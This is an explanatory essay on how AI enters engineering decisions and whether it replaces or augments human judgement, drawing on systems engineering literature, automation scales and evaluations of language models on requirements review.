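# Whether AI Will Replace Human Judgement in Engineering Decisions

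## How engineering decisions are made and where AI enters them

An engineering decision is a choice about what a technical system must do, which design to use, whether the result is safe enough to use, or when someone should intervene while it runs. People have made nearly all of these choices, using computers for arithmetic and simple controllers, such as thermostats, for routine adjustments. Artificial intelligence (AI) can now draft requirements, propose designs, generate tests and act on its own inside a running system. Engineers must therefore decide which decisions AI should take over and which it should only help with.

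Much of the discussion takes place in systems engineering, the discipline of defining, designing, integrating and checking a complex system as a whole, over its full life. NIST's *systems engineering*, an entry in the US standards institute's glossary, describes the job as turning stakeholders' needs and constraints into a solution and then supporting it for as long as it lasts. INCOSE's *Systems Engineering*, the definition from the International Council on Systems Engineering, allows a system to include people, services, information and natural elements as well as hardware and software. SEBoK's *Systems Engineering Overview*, part of the profession's online body of knowledge, places construction, manufacturing, funding and general management outside the discipline. For example, an aircraft's systems engineers make sure that the wing, engines, flight software and pilots' training work together,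 but they do not build the wing.

### One product, from requirements to operation

One example is a system that tracks surgical instruments in a hospital. Surgeons can use up to 250 tools in one operation, and staff count them by hand before and after, according to *Smart Tools*, a project description from Harvard's Wyss Institute. Sometimes an object stays inside the patient. Hadar, Levy and Winokur (2022) report in *Management and Detection System for Medical Surgical Equipment* that this often results from staff mistakes or miscommunication and can cause infection or death. The tracking system addresses the problem with radio-frequency identification (RFID), in which each instrument carries a small tag that a reader identifies by radio.

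The first decisions concern requirements, the statements of what the system must do and how well. *AI-Assisted Requirements Engineering* (Levy, Winokur and colleagues, 2026) compared AI tools with engineers using the requirements of one such tracker. It had 31 stakeholder requirements, which record what the people around the system need, and 76 system requirements, which turn those needs into statements that engineers can build to and test. Some described functions, such as locating instruments in real time, checking that the set is complete before the first incision, and raising alerts automatically. Others described qualities such as reliability, security and compatibility with the hospital's computers. Three certified systems engineers each judged every requirement good or not good, then met to settle their differences. A requirement that the tracker be "fast" would fail such a review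 because nobody could say what test the tracker had to pass.

Engineers then compare designs. They might build the readers into the instrument table, mount them at the doors of the operating room, or give a nurse a handheld one. These options differ in cost, coverage and the chance of missing a tag under a metal tray. Trials help with some of this comparison. In Houston Methodist's *RFID Technology*, researcher Stuart Corr reports that the Smart Table system accounted for items much faster than manual methods in simulated cardiovascular operations. A hospital would also want to know how often the system misses a tag, and no trial can determine how much money a lower miss rate is worth.

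At a design review, people who did not produce the design examine it against the requirements and decide whether work should continue. Verification then checks the built system against its requirements, while validation checks whether it serves the people who will use it. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an article in the same body of knowledge, Brown, McDermott and colleagues break validation into four steps: obtain test results, compare them with the expected results, work out the degree of compliance, and decide whether it is acceptable. A computer can handle the first three steps. But if the tracker finds 998 of 1,000 tagged instruments, somebody has to decide whether two missed instruments in a thousand are tolerable in a device meant to prevent clamps from being left inside patients. Brown and colleagues treat expert judgement as a key part of this fourth step.

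Release is the decision to let the hospital use the system. After that, the tracker decides thousands of times a day which instruments are present and whether to raise an alert. Nurses still decide whether to believe an alert or recount the instruments, and engineers decide when to change the software.

Mistakes in this sequence cost more to fix the later they are found. *MARQ* (2026), a paper on an AI tool for checking requirements, repeats estimates from 2004 and 2008 of the cost of correcting a requirements error. Correcting the error costs about 8 times as much during design as at the requirements stage, 20 times as much during manufacturing, 100 times as much during integration and testing, and more than 1,500 times as much once the system is in operation. These estimates are old, and a tracker that receives software updates over a network is presumably cheaper to repair than they suggest,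 but they help explain why engineers hold so many reviews before release.

### Two decision loops

A decision loop is a cycle of gathering information, choosing, acting and learning from the result. The tracker has one loop while people design it and another while it runs.

| | Designing the tracker | The tracker at work |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Interviews with nurses, trial data, cost estimates | Radio signals from the tags |
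| Choosing | Where to put the readers; how weak a signal still counts as a tag | Whether a clamp is on the table; whether the set is complete |
| Acting | Fix the design and order parts | Stay silent or raise an alert |
| Learning | Test results and review comments | Staff confirm or dismiss the alert |
| Time for one turn | Days to months | Milliseconds to seconds |

Keeping a person "in the loop" means something different in each column. During design, an AI tool can propose a layout for the readers, but nothing happens until an engineer adopts it, and the engineer has time to ask a colleague or reconsider. During operation, nobody can approve each tag reading, because a tracker that waited for approval would be slower than counting by hand. People can instead watch the tracker, respond to alerts and switch it off. Zoe Szajnfarber, Tom McDermott and Valerie Sitterle describe that arrangement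 in INCOSE's *A Decade of AI and Systems Engineering* (2026), a special issue of the society's magazine *INSIGHT*. They write that in most practical systems that include AI, a person is still at least "on" the loop and can shut the system down when it goes wrong. All three work with the Systems Engineering Research Center (SERC), a university-based centre that does research for the US Department of Defense.

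Decisions in the design loop also set the rules for the operating loop, so people exercise much of their control over a fast machine before it is switched on. For example, whoever sets the weakest signal that counts as a tag decides, perhaps in one afternoon, how the tracker will behave in every later operation.

The design loop may not stay slow either. Szajnfarber and colleagues report that AI tools that turn plain-language instructions or sketches into formal system models can shorten cycle times by orders of magnitude. If the machine's part of a design task takes minutes instead of weeks, the slow part becomes the engineer's reading of the output, a problem that operators of fast systems have faced for much longer than designers.

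### AI4SE and SE4AI

Systems engineers use two abbreviations for the ways AI enters their work. AI4SE, "AI for systems engineering", means using AI to do systems engineering. SE4AI, "systems engineering for AI", means using systems engineering to build dependable systems that contain AI. The distinction is roughly between AI that helps design a system and AI that helps operate one.

Engineers have found several uses of the first kind. In their survey for INCOSE, Szajnfarber and colleagues list tools that analyse large, untidy data sets, generate or translate formal models, guide engineers through complicated information, and check requirements and numerical results. Brown and colleagues add tools that advise architects based on decisions in earlier systems and tools that search for awkward boundary cases to test. On the tracker project, an AI tool might flag the word "fast" in a requirement,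 propose ten layouts for the readers, and write a test in which one tagged clamp lies on top of another. Szajnfarber and colleagues report more success so far with checking requirements than with writing them, though they expect the writing to change "sooner than you think".

The same project would involve SE4AI if the tracker used a trained model to tell a faint tag on the table from a strong one in the next room. Engineers can read the rules in a conventional program, but a trained model's behaviour comes from data, and Brown and colleagues stress how hard it is to predict what the model will do with new data. It can also fail in ways that the usual life-cycle checks were not designed to catch.

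How much has to change depends on the kind of AI. Szajnfarber and colleagues suggest that if the developers freeze the model before delivery, acceptance testing might proceed much as it does for other products. But these models are fragile when their surroundings change, so engineers need a way to notice errors after release. For example, a model trained in a spacious operating room could misread tags in a cramped one full of metal. Szajnfarber and colleagues consider generative AI that deals directly with inexperienced users even harder to assure, because no surrounding physics damps its erratic behaviour.

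### How the profession came to speak of augmentation

Systems engineers used AI long before chatbots. According to Levy and colleagues, rule-based programs checked requirements documents for internal consistency in the 1980s. The term "augmented intelligence" reached the profession's institutions in 2018, when INCOSE chartered a challenge team on the subject. Under its charter, quoted in Petrotta's *Augmented Intelligence for Systems Engineering* (2019), the team was to look for approaches that "enhance human capabilities in systems engineering". Petrotta himself described augmented intelligence as "a complement, not a replacement" to human intelligence.

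The phrase "augmented intelligence" reflected a view of what machines could not do well. *Implementing Augmented Intelligence in Systems Engineering* (Petrotta and Peterson, 2018) named visual interpretation, abstract pattern matching and broad inference from experience as tasks at which human engineers excelled and AI struggled. The claim about visual interpretation has become less convincing. Szajnfarber and colleagues note that by 2026 developers were evaluating models that combine visual reasoning with language for self-driving cars. A case for augmentation based on AI's weaknesses needs regular revision.

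The abbreviations AI4SE and SE4AI date from an INCOSE workshop on the future of systems engineering in early 2019. INCOSE formed its AI working group the same year. *Roadmap for AI and SE* (McDermott, 2023) sets out the group's charter, which is to spread knowledge of AI among systems engineers and to explore how AI and systems engineering influence each other. In March 2020, SERC researchers filled an issue of *INSIGHT* with articles on the subject, including a research roadmap by McDermott and four colleagues. In that issue, "AI" stood for "augmented" as well as "artificial" intelligence, and the introduction compares AI in engineering practice to a lever or a pulley, which gives a mechanical advantage (SERC, *INCOSE INSIGHT*, 2020). The issue became the magazine's most downloaded, according to *AI4SE and SE4AI Exploration* (Bank, Herber and Bradley, 2026).

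That October, SERC and the US Army held the first of what became yearly workshops, online, with 15 presentations and more than 200 registrations. SERC's *AI4SE 2020 Report* (2020) sorted the roadmap into five categories. Under "Augmented Engineering", it predicted that AI would increasingly augment the work of engineers. Under "Automation & Human-Machine Teaming", it stated that the purpose of AI in systems "is generally automation of human tasks and decisions". The report thus expected AI to help engineers, but to take over some decisions from the people who operate what engineers build. It helps to know which of these groups later statements about augmentation refer to.

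The workshops grew from 17 presentations in 2022 to 24 in 2023, 40 in 2024 and 60 in 2025, according to Megan Clifford's history of the series in the 2026 INCOSE issue. Their focus also shifted from what AI might do for systems engineering towards the evidence, testing and governance that an organisation needs before it relies on AI.

The 2025 workshop in Washington sold out, with more than 250 people attending in person or online. Of those registered, 39% came from academia, 38% from industry, 16% from government and the military, and 7% from federally funded research centres. The organisers concluded in their summary (SERC, 2025) that the talks and discussions showed AI to be "capable of augmenting, not replacing, human expertise across high-stakes domains". Their conclusion matters because they convene the field, but it condenses two days of talks and they give no measurements to support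 it. They also disclose that Google's Gemini partly generated the summary's key points, so an AI tool may have helped write the statement there that human oversight "remain[s] essential". The disclosure does not cover the conclusion about augmentation, which comes after the key points.

*INSIGHT* covered the subject again in June 2026, and McDermott's introduction to that issue treats AI4SE and SE4AI as a single feedback process. Once AI does part of the engineering, engineers have to assure the tool and redesign the work around it. AI then helps with assurance, for instance by generating far more test cases than a person could write.

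Szajnfarber and colleagues illustrate the redesign with a medical clinic. The clinic can give doctors an AI tool that transcribes notes, which leaves their job much as it was. Alternatively, it can reorganise so that nurses with AI support assess patients first and doctors see only the difficult cases. Doctors then no longer decide which patients need a doctor, even though no machine has replaced anyone outright.

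AI agents make that kind of reorganisation practical in engineering. By late 2026 these programs can reason through many steps, keep a memory of what they have done, use other software and carry out complex workflows on their own. SERC's *AI4SE & SE4AI Workshop 2026* (2026) gives the programme for the seventh workshop, in September, which included demonstrations of agents for building system models, analysing security and working directly on a project's store of engineering knowledge. One technical session covered delegating work to such agents and relying on the results.

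## What it means to replace an engineer or to augment one

An engineer who delegates work to an AI agent may be handing over a calculation or the decision that the calculation informs. Replacement means giving a machine a decision that a person used to make, so that no person decides the individual case. Augmentation means using AI to improve a person's work while that person keeps the authority to decide. One change can do both, because a machine that takes over a small decision can help the same engineer make a larger one.

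### Tasks, workflows, decision rights and jobs

A task is a piece of work with a definite output, such as calculating the frequency at which a bracket will vibrate. Tasks contain small decisions, such as how finely to divide the bracket's shape for the calculation. Software that makes those decisions has replaced the engineer in the task, while augmenting the engineer in choosing a bracket.

A workflow is the chain of tasks and handovers that leads from a need to a result. A machine replaces the people in a workflow when it completes every step without waiting for a person. SERC's *2025 AI4SE SE4AI Final Report v2.1* (2026) describes a partial change, in which the systems engineer moves from building models to coordinating the work of people and AI, with human checkpoints.

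A decision right is the recognised authority to make a particular kind of decision, such as approving a part for manufacture. Even a very simple machine can be given one. If a company rules that the lightest bracket to pass its tests goes straight into production, a spreadsheet can make the decision. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI that helps keep computing services running, similarly contrasts a basic controller that can carry out one pre-approved repair by itself with a far more capable AI investigator that chooses its own diagnostic queries but may have no permission to change anything.

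A job combines many tasks and decision rights, and employers can cut jobs without giving a machine any of those rights. Suppose ten engineers each approve 20 designs a month. If AI prepares the material so well that two of them can approve all 200, people still make every decision, but eight engineers lose their jobs.

Szajnfarber, McDermott and Sitterle use similar levels in INCOSE's *INSIGHT* (2026): individual work, workflows, the work system and the workforce. Their scheme has no separate level for decision rights, which researchers have studied little. In *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026), Espinal Maya reviewed 120 papers on people, technology and the design of work. Only 14 dealt directly with who has the authority to decide, while 87 dealt with workers' psychological and social conditions.

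### Keeping a decision in name only

Hill and Nicoli (2026), in *Human-Centric Digital Engineering*, describe AI at NASA as an assistant that leaves the decisions to people. One of their examples is a small bracket that had to attach at two points, weigh as little as possible and avoid resonating with launch vibrations. They report that a sheet-metal version weighed about 13 grams but reached only half the target frequency, while a conventional machined version exceeded the target but weighed about 36 grams. Software that searches for efficient shapes then produced a bracket that weighed about 10 grams and exceeded the target by 69%. A variant designed for machining weighed about 14 grams and exceeded it by 87%.

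Suppose an engineer has to choose between the two generated brackets. One saves about four grams and the other is easier to machine. More simulation will not settle what four grams are worth on this spacecraft.

Software could still do every task around the choice while the engineer makes the decision. It could generate both shapes, simulate the launch, estimate what each would cost to make, search old projects for similar parts that cracked, and draft a one-page comparison with a recommendation. The engineer would then read the page, remember that the project may need a spare at short notice, and pick the heavier bracket because any machine shop can make one.

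The same arrangement can also work differently. The software generates 200 shapes and shows two. It has already fixed a price per gram, which the page doesn't show. Every figure comes from the same tool, so the engineer has nothing to check it against. Forty such pages arrive that afternoon. Rejecting one requires a written reason, while approving one takes a click. The engineer approves all forty. The company's procedures haven't changed, but the engineer's decision right is now nominal because there is no practical way to use it.

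Forty approvals in a row do not prove that an engineer has stopped exercising judgement, since the software may have chosen well forty times. For the decision to be the engineer's, they must have had enough time and information to choose differently, and been free to do so without a penalty. The choice of which options to show the engineer also matters. In a newsletter editorial, PPI (2026), a systems engineering company, wrote that the new tools can "frame decisions at scale". A person or program that narrows 200 brackets to two has made most of the decision before the engineer sees them.

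The economists Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Espinal Maya applies this distinction to AI at work and associates real authority with the worker's knowledge of the situation. On that account, the engineer who thought of the spare part had real authority. The people who configured the software had most of it during the afternoon of forty approvals, though they may not have known it.

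Hill and Nicoli fear that people will defer to AI in this way under schedule or financial pressure, or out of apathy. They propose training everyone in how to disagree with the machine, including how to annotate its output, override it and feed corrections back into the model. This training would help the engineer with forty pages only if there were also time that afternoon to use it.

### The scales of automation

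Engineers were grading how people and computers divide decisions long before AI agents existed. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. The table applies the ten levels of their scale to the bracket.

| Level | What the computer does | The bracket |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out what the person has decided | The engineer picks a design and a machine cuts it |
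| 2 | Helps to work out the options | Software lists possible shapes |
| 3 | Also suggests one option | Software recommends a shape |
| 4 | Selects an action, which the person may or may not take | Software prepares an order that the engineer can ignore |
| 5 | Selects an action and takes it if the person approves | Software places the order after the engineer approves |
| 6 | Selects an action and tells the person in time to stop it | Software will order on Friday unless the engineer objects |
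| 7 | Does the whole job and tells the person afterwards | Software orders the bracket and reports it |
| 8 | Does the whole job and tells the person only if asked | Software orders the bracket and keeps a record |
| 9 | Does the whole job and decides whether to tell the person | Software reports only the orders it considers worth reporting |
| 10 | Decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell the person | Software decides whether the project needs a bracket |

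The scale shows that a machine can gain authority in small steps, with no obvious point at which it takes over. At level 5 a person is in the loop, since nothing happens without their approval. At level 6 the machine's choice stands if the engineer says nothing, so replacement begins there unless the engineer actually considers each order. From level 7 to level 9 the computer does the same work, and only how much the person knows about it changes, which matters a great deal to anyone who has to examine the decisions later.

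A single number, however, may not show which parts of the work are automated. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divide the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing it. Designers can choose a different level of automation for each. The bracket software might collect and analyse the information by itself, only recommend a choice, and leave the ordering to a clerk. Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to judge such a system mainly by its effects on people, including their workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. They stress that automation changes what people do as well as taking work away from them.

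But the four functions overlap. If the analysis discards 198 shapes, it has done much of the selecting, even when the designers set selection to a low level of automation.

Sheridan himself was surprised at how seriously people took the ten levels. In a paper hosted by the STS Roundtable, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects that on a one-dimensional scale, more automation always means less human control. He thinks a system can have a lot of both. For example, software for designing brackets could generate and test thousands of shapes by itself while letting the engineer change the price per gram and see how the ranking changes.

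Newer scales for AI agents give more weight to authority. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* grades a system by the strongest action it can take without a new human decision, regardless of its model size or fluency. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) grades agents by the role left to the user, from an operator at level 1 to an observer at level 5, who can read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch. At level 4 the user is an approver, and the paper lists how to prevent "meaningless approvals" as an open question. Showing that a system's approvals are meaningful therefore takes evidence beyond its level on the scale.

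Job titles are a poor guide to whether an AI replaces an engineer or augments one. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) points out that teams of AI agents often have labels such as "planner" and "critic", which may not specify who has the right to make which decisions. Similarly, calling an AI an assistant does not settle what happens when it and the engineer disagree.

### The argument for augmentation

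The case for keeping people in charge of engineering decisions rests on four premises: the decisions depend on context that the machine lacks, a person with a machine decides better than either alone, the decisions involve values that people must supply, and someone must be accountable for them.

The premises about context and teamwork concern what machines can do now, so better machines could make them false. The premises about values and answerability largely concern legitimacy, meaning who is entitled to decide and who owes others an explanation. If true, they would hold even for a machine that never made a mistake. Hill and Nicoli make both kinds of claim in one paper. Their claim that computers "cannot yet replace human curiosity" is limited to the present, but they assign final decisions and responsibility to people "regardless of the technology involved".

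Engineers rarely write down everything a decision depends on. Kang and Shaw (2024), in *tl;dr*, an essay on software engineering, observe that a finished product does not record the alternatives its designers considered or why they rejected them, and that this knowledge disappears when the designers leave. They also discuss a Lufthansa flight that overran a runway in 1993, killing two people. The aircraft's software used wheel speed to detect that it had landed, but the wheels aquaplaned on the wet runway. Testing software against its specification cannot catch a mistaken belief about the world in the specification itself. Kang and Shaw conclude that machines are unlikely ever to take over all the work of understanding a problem and exploring designs for it.

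Early experience with AI tools gives the premise some support. Szajnfarber and colleagues report that AI-drafted requirements often lacked context and needed heavy rework, which increased the expertise required.

But the people behind the Lufthansa software lacked the context too. Better record-keeping can also supply much of the missing context, since a company can document its reasons and connect the AI to its archives. *Software-Engineering-as-an-Artifact* (Frattini, Feldt and Lenberg, 2026) proposes that a machine should hand a case to a person at the points that depend on what engineers cannot write down. On that view, the premise justifies having a person at some points in a workflow but not at every decision. One manager interviewed for the paper, who leads AI engineering at an automotive company, cited the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we know more than we can tell" and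 expects those points to be hard to remove.

Feldt, Lenberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Semi-Executable Stack* that a tool can change an organisation without matching its best engineer, because it only has to be adequate compared with the expert attention actually available. This objection applies to any argument based on how capable AI is. An AI that knows less about brackets than NASA's best structural engineer may still assess them better than a tired engineer who has three minutes for each. How closely machines match engineers' judgement has to be tested, and the results keep changing.

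INCOSE's *Impacts of The Digital Transformation*, part of the society's vision for the profession, describes systems engineers who "partner with machines to combine creativity and automation". Hill and Nicoli report that generative design tools at NASA raised system performance by 20% and cut mass by 30–40%, with engineers balancing the proposed shapes against the needs of manufacture and maintenance. Language models also drafted operating procedures for the agency's new engineering software, saving months of labour and adding some good practices the team had not considered.

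These results show that engineers do better with the tools than without them. Hill and Nicoli report no comparison with software working alone, so the results don't show whether adding an engineer improves on the software's own performance. The IEEE Systems Council's talk abstract *Role of AI-ML in Systems Engineering to Support Human Decision Making* describes complex systems as needing decision support "well beyond the capacity of human reasoning alone". If so, the person receiving that support may be unable to tell when it is wrong. Szajnfarber and colleagues write that many systems designed around the separate strengths of people and AI fail once designers combine them, and experiments on combined teams have had mixed results.

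A better defence of this premise concerns skill. Espinal Maya describes an economic model in which a firm may hold back from delegating decisions to AI even when the AI performs better, because people who no longer make decisions have less reason to develop their judgement. Hill and Nicoli also warn that users who don't understand the theory behind a tool cannot tell its correct results from its wrong ones. This is a reason to have engineers make some decisions for practice, if the organisation will need their judgement later.

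Szajnfarber and colleagues base their strongest claim for human involvement on values. They expect that systems engineering workflows "intentionally may never be fully automated", because new systems need so much human input about the values behind them. "Intentionally" here means that people would choose not to automate the work fully, whether or not a machine could do it.

People can, however, supply values in advance. Managers can set a price per gram once, and software can apply it to a thousand brackets more consistently than a team of engineers would. Under the premise, people would then keep the right to set the price, while the software decided each bracket. But people often find out what they want only when they see the options. Kang and Shaw note that users struggle to say what they want from software before they have used it. The engineer who thought of the spare part may not have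 known how much ease of manufacture mattered until then. So someone has to be able to revise the price when a case shows that it is wrong, which takes far less work than approving every bracket.

Better machines may also refute this premise if it means that machines cannot work out what people value. The premise could instead mean that the people who will live with a system are entitled to a say in it, and even a perfect prediction of their wishes would not give them that say. But this reading gives engineers no special standing. With the surgical tracker, patients and nurses have at least as good a claim as engineers to decide how many missed instruments are tolerable.

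When a part fails, people want someone to answer for it by explaining the choice, accepting the consequences and putting things right. Hill and Nicoli argue that NASA, as a public agency, owes the public transparency and accountability, and that this requires oversight with a human in the loop.

Yet people can answer for decisions that they did not make or approve one by one. A programmer answers for a program without reading the machine code that a compiler translates it into. A telecommunications manager whom Frattini and colleagues interviewed wants AI that builds software to be "as reliable as a compiler is". A compiler's output is easier to judge than an AI's design, because a programming language defines what the compiler has to preserve, and nothing defines a good bracket so exactly. Still, someone can answer for a machine's decisions if they accepted the machine on good grounds and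 can stop it, although law and professional rules may demand more. If the company keeps the engineer with forty pages only to have a name on the form, it has somebody to blame, but the public learns nothing about why the bracket failed.

The premises about legitimacy last longer than those about ability. But if the machine comes to choose better brackets than people do, relying on legitimacy to keep the choice with people means accepting some worse brackets. Defenders of augmentation seldom have to face this while people still seem to improve the result.

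### What people in the field expect

Forecasts about AI in engineering often seem to conflict because they concern different levels of the work. At the task level, Szajnfarber and colleagues expect AI to change how engineers build models and write requirements soon, much as it has already moved software developers away from coding by hand. They expect the skills of a good systems engineer, such as critical thinking and deciding under uncertainty, to become more valuable. They also claim that whole workflows may never be fully automated, but this is the judgement of three experienced researchers, not the result of a study. In the introduction to the same issue, McDermott predicts that AI will have transformed systems engineering workflows by 2030, but concedes that "we would be wrong" if we tried to predict AI itself that far ahead.

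Hill and Nicoli are mainly concerned with decision rights, which they would leave with people however good the machines become. They recognise that this is difficult in practice, because design reviews often get less time than reviews of equally complex projects once did, and organisations have begun to treat the risk of missed errors as a business calculation. They want to remove mental effort that contributes nothing to the decision, such as hunting for data across several tools or reconciling conflicting definitions, so that reviewers can give more attention to the engineering. That would let people examine more decisions, though nothing suggests they could keep pace with software that produces 200 brackets at a time.

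The most quoted deadline comes from Langdon Morris, a futurist and strategy consultant. *IS2025 Keynote Speakers* (Schuh, 2025) lists his keynote at INCOSE's symposium in Ottawa for 28 July 2025. The editor of *INSIGHT* quotes Morris as telling systems engineers that AI was fundamentally changing their work, and that within 18 months they should be "prepared for a much different way of working". The 18 months end in January 2027. The forecast is too vague to test, and it does not predict that machines will take over engineers' authority to make decisions.

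Gery (2025), an attendee from a software vendor, adds in *Impressions of INCOSE IS2025* that Morris thought artificial general intelligence could emerge by 2029, followed in 2030 or 2031 by a "singularity" beyond human comprehension. If anything like that happened, the premises about ability would fail within a few years, and the argument for augmentation would have to rest on legitimacy.

Frattini and colleagues describe the largest transfer of decisions to AI, though only for software. In their scenario, companies write down how they develop software as instructions and skills that AI agents can carry out. The agents eventually form an "engine" that builds and updates software directly from requirements. People maintain the engine rather than engineer its products, and when a product has a defect, they look for the instruction that caused it. Simple versions, such as Lovable and Replit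 Agent, already exist for web applications. Frattini and colleagues call the full scenario deliberately extreme and think safety-critical systems may follow "later, if at all".

Frattini and colleagues tested the idea in interviews with four managers in finance, medical technology, cars and telecommunications. Three gave it the top score for plausibility, and the automotive manager gave it two out of five. This is thin evidence, as the researchers admit. Three of the four managers hold AI-specific roles, and "plausible" meant only that the scenario might happen. The finance manager's comments are more informative. That manager's company already builds new items this way, but the manager gave the scenario a middling score for desirability because of the jobs it could destroy. A few companies might end up maintaining engines for everyone else, and the software industry could shrink.

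Feldt and colleagues, who include all three people who wrote that scenario, see the same change as an expansion of engineering. They predict that people will have to engineer prompts, monitoring, escalation rules and sign-off routines as carefully as they now engineer code. Both predictions could come true, with more kinds of things to engineer and fewer people employed to do it. Escalation rules would then deserve particular care, because whoever writes the rule for when an engine must call a person decides which of the engine's choices anyone will examine before they take effect.

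## Engineering judgement and how far machines match it

Engineering judgement is an engineer's reasoned choice where rules, data and models do not settle the matter. Making such a choice well takes several abilities, and a machine can have some of them without the others. Anyone who writes a rule for when a machine must call an engineer needs to know which decisions the machine makes well, and that is hard to find out while people treat judgement as a single ability.

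### The parts of judgement

Suppose a draft requirement for the surgical tracker reads, "The system shall quickly locate all instruments in the operating room." The table shows what a good engineer might do with this requirement and how to test whether a machine does the same.

| Part of judgement | What the engineer concludes | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting a defect | This sentence needs rewriting | Compare the verdict with experts' verdicts, or with planted defects |
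| Giving the right reason | Nobody has asked how long a surgeon can wait before closing the patient | See whether a repair based on that reason removes the problem |
| Estimating feasibility | The readers probably can't find a clamp under a metal tray in two seconds | Build or simulate the system and compare |
| Trading one goal against another | A slower search that misses fewer clamps is worth the wait | Check that the choices are consistent and that the people affected accept the reasons |
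| Noticing that the problem is wrongly posed | Surgeons here mostly leave sponges behind, and the sponges carry no tags | Plant a mistake in the brief and see who objects |

The tests become harder to build further down the table. Experts can mark a hundred requirements in an afternoon, but there is no answer key for how to trade waiting time against missed clamps. Research has concentrated on what is easier to test. *Advancing systems engineering with artificial intelligence* (Poulsen, Guertler and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 33 papers on AI in systems engineering and found that 22 dealt with requirements and only seven with validation.

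### Finding a defect and explaining it

Levy and colleagues compared AI with practising systems engineers. They sent a survey to more than 300 engineers, and 21 completed it, most with at least eight years' experience. Each engineer judged 20 of the tracker's requirements acceptable or problematic, and marked which of seven quality criteria each one broke. Claude Sonnet 3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 assessed the same requirements. The researchers had picked these 20 because the models disagreed about them, so the scores do not show how well AI would do on an ordinary set.

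Levy and colleagues report that Claude matched the engineers' individual judgements 85% of the time, compared with 48% for Llama and 45% for GPT-4. They conclude that modern language models can classify requirements about as accurately as experienced systems engineers.

The 85% cannot be agreement with individual engineers. A model gives one answer per requirement, so it cannot match both the engineers who found a problem and those who did not. On one requirement, 10 of 19 engineers found a problem, so the best possible answer matches only those 10. Adding up the larger group for all 20 requirements in the paper's table gives 273 of 394 judgements, so no model could have scored above 69%. Levy and colleagues count 380 valid responses, not 394, but even if the 14 judgements left out of that count all came from the smaller groups, the maximum would rise only to 72%.

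However, 85% is exactly 17 out of 20, so the figure probably counts matches with the engineers' consensus on each requirement. GPT-4's 45% would then be nine out of 20. Llama's score, 47.9% before rounding, is not a whole number out of 20, so this explanation is incomplete.

If it is right, Claude's score is much less impressive than it looks. The consensus was "not good" for 18 of the 20 requirements, so a program that always printed "not good" would have beaten Claude by one requirement. The gap between the models may also exist only because Claude rejected more requirements than the others did. The reported margin of error, about 3.6 percentage points, is based on 380 separate judgements. If it were based on the 20 requirements instead, it would be roughly four times as wide.

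A more reliable finding from the same table is that experienced engineers often disagree. On an average requirement they split about 69 to 31. Anthropic found similar disagreement when it built a test of judgement about proposals for AI safety research. It estimates that human researchers agree with the preferred answers in its 92 paired comparisons only 77% of the time. A machine that contradicts one engineer may therefore be no further from the truth than another engineer would be, and the claim that it "matches expert judgement" means little unless we know which experts it was compared with and how often they agree with each other.

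An AI and an engineer can also reach the same verdict for different reasons, which Levy and colleagues call the "rationale gap". The models tended to cite broken writing rules, while the engineers cared more about ambiguity, missing context and the requirement's purpose. With the tracker, an AI might flag "quickly" as vague and propose "within two seconds", which would make the requirement testable without establishing whether two seconds is fast enough for a surgeon. A score that counts only verdicts would still record the AI and the engineer as agreeing. Levy and colleagues publish accuracy figures for the verdicts but not for the reasons, so the size of the gap is unknown.

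They turn the gap into a proposed division of work:

| Is the requirement... | The AI's part | The engineer's part |
|---|---|---|
| unambiguous? | Flag vague wording | Resolve ambiguity that depends on the field or the context |
| singular (one idea only)? | Split compound statements | Approve the split |
| independent of any one solution? | Flag wording that assumes a design | Check it against the system's architecture |
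| complete? | Flag missing units, values and limits | Check it against what stakeholders need |
| verifiable? | Look for measurable targets | Confirm that the project can actually run the test |
| essential? | Flag possible duplicates | Decide whether the system needs it |
| feasible? | Flag extreme values | Judge whether technology, budget and schedule allow it |

The AI would first go through the draft and suggest fixes for simple wording faults. An engineer would then accept or change them, and use the time saved to judge whether each requirement is necessary and achievable.

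This is a sensible way to start, but the experiment did not test it. The surveyed engineers judged only 9% of the requirements infeasible, so there were few infeasible examples for testing whether AI can assess feasibility. Levy and colleagues had also dropped two of INCOSE's nine criteria in advance, including whether a requirement is correct, because they thought AI could not assess them without knowledge of the field and the organisation. A requirement that was clear and testable but wrong would therefore pass the remaining seven.

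In a second test, the models sorted 969 software requirements into those that describe functions and those that describe qualities. It adds little, because the published results conflict. For example, the paper's text lists 44.6% as Claude's score, but a table lists it as GPT-4's.

A newer test covers a smaller judgement: whether two differently named pieces of data, such as "part number" and "item ID", mean the same thing. In an article in the June 2026 issue of INCOSE's magazine *INSIGHT*, researchers describe software that recommends merging the two, keeping them apart or leaving the case to an analyst, who always makes the final decision. With a commercial model running in the cloud, about 90–95% of the accepted merge recommendations were right, at less than four cents per decision. With a model running on local computers, about 80% were right. Each figure is based on a few dozen merges,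 and the researchers treat them as rough indications. The software's option to leave a case undecided, which Levy and colleagues did not give their models, is useful because a wrong merge can spread through every document that uses the data.

### Estimating what is feasible

A person who writes requirements has to supply the numbers as well as check the wording. In *Trust at Your Own Peril*, Topcu, Husain and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Claude on this work, using as their benchmark Bulldog, a fictional unmanned military vehicle that finds and neutralises threats such as landmines. Staff at the US Defense Acquisition University had invented Bulldog for teaching, so expert-written documents already existed. The researchers divided these documents into 52 passages and asked each model to write every passage from a description of the vehicle and a short prompt.

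The researchers first used a program called MAUVE to measure how closely the AI's text resembled the experts', on a scale from 0 to 1. With loosely worded prompts, every model scored almost zero. When the researchers told the models how long each answer should be, the scores jumped to between 0.91 and 0.99. The main change was the length limit, so better engineering in the answers cannot explain the jump. A high score meant that a passage had the right form, which is also what a busy reviewer sees first.

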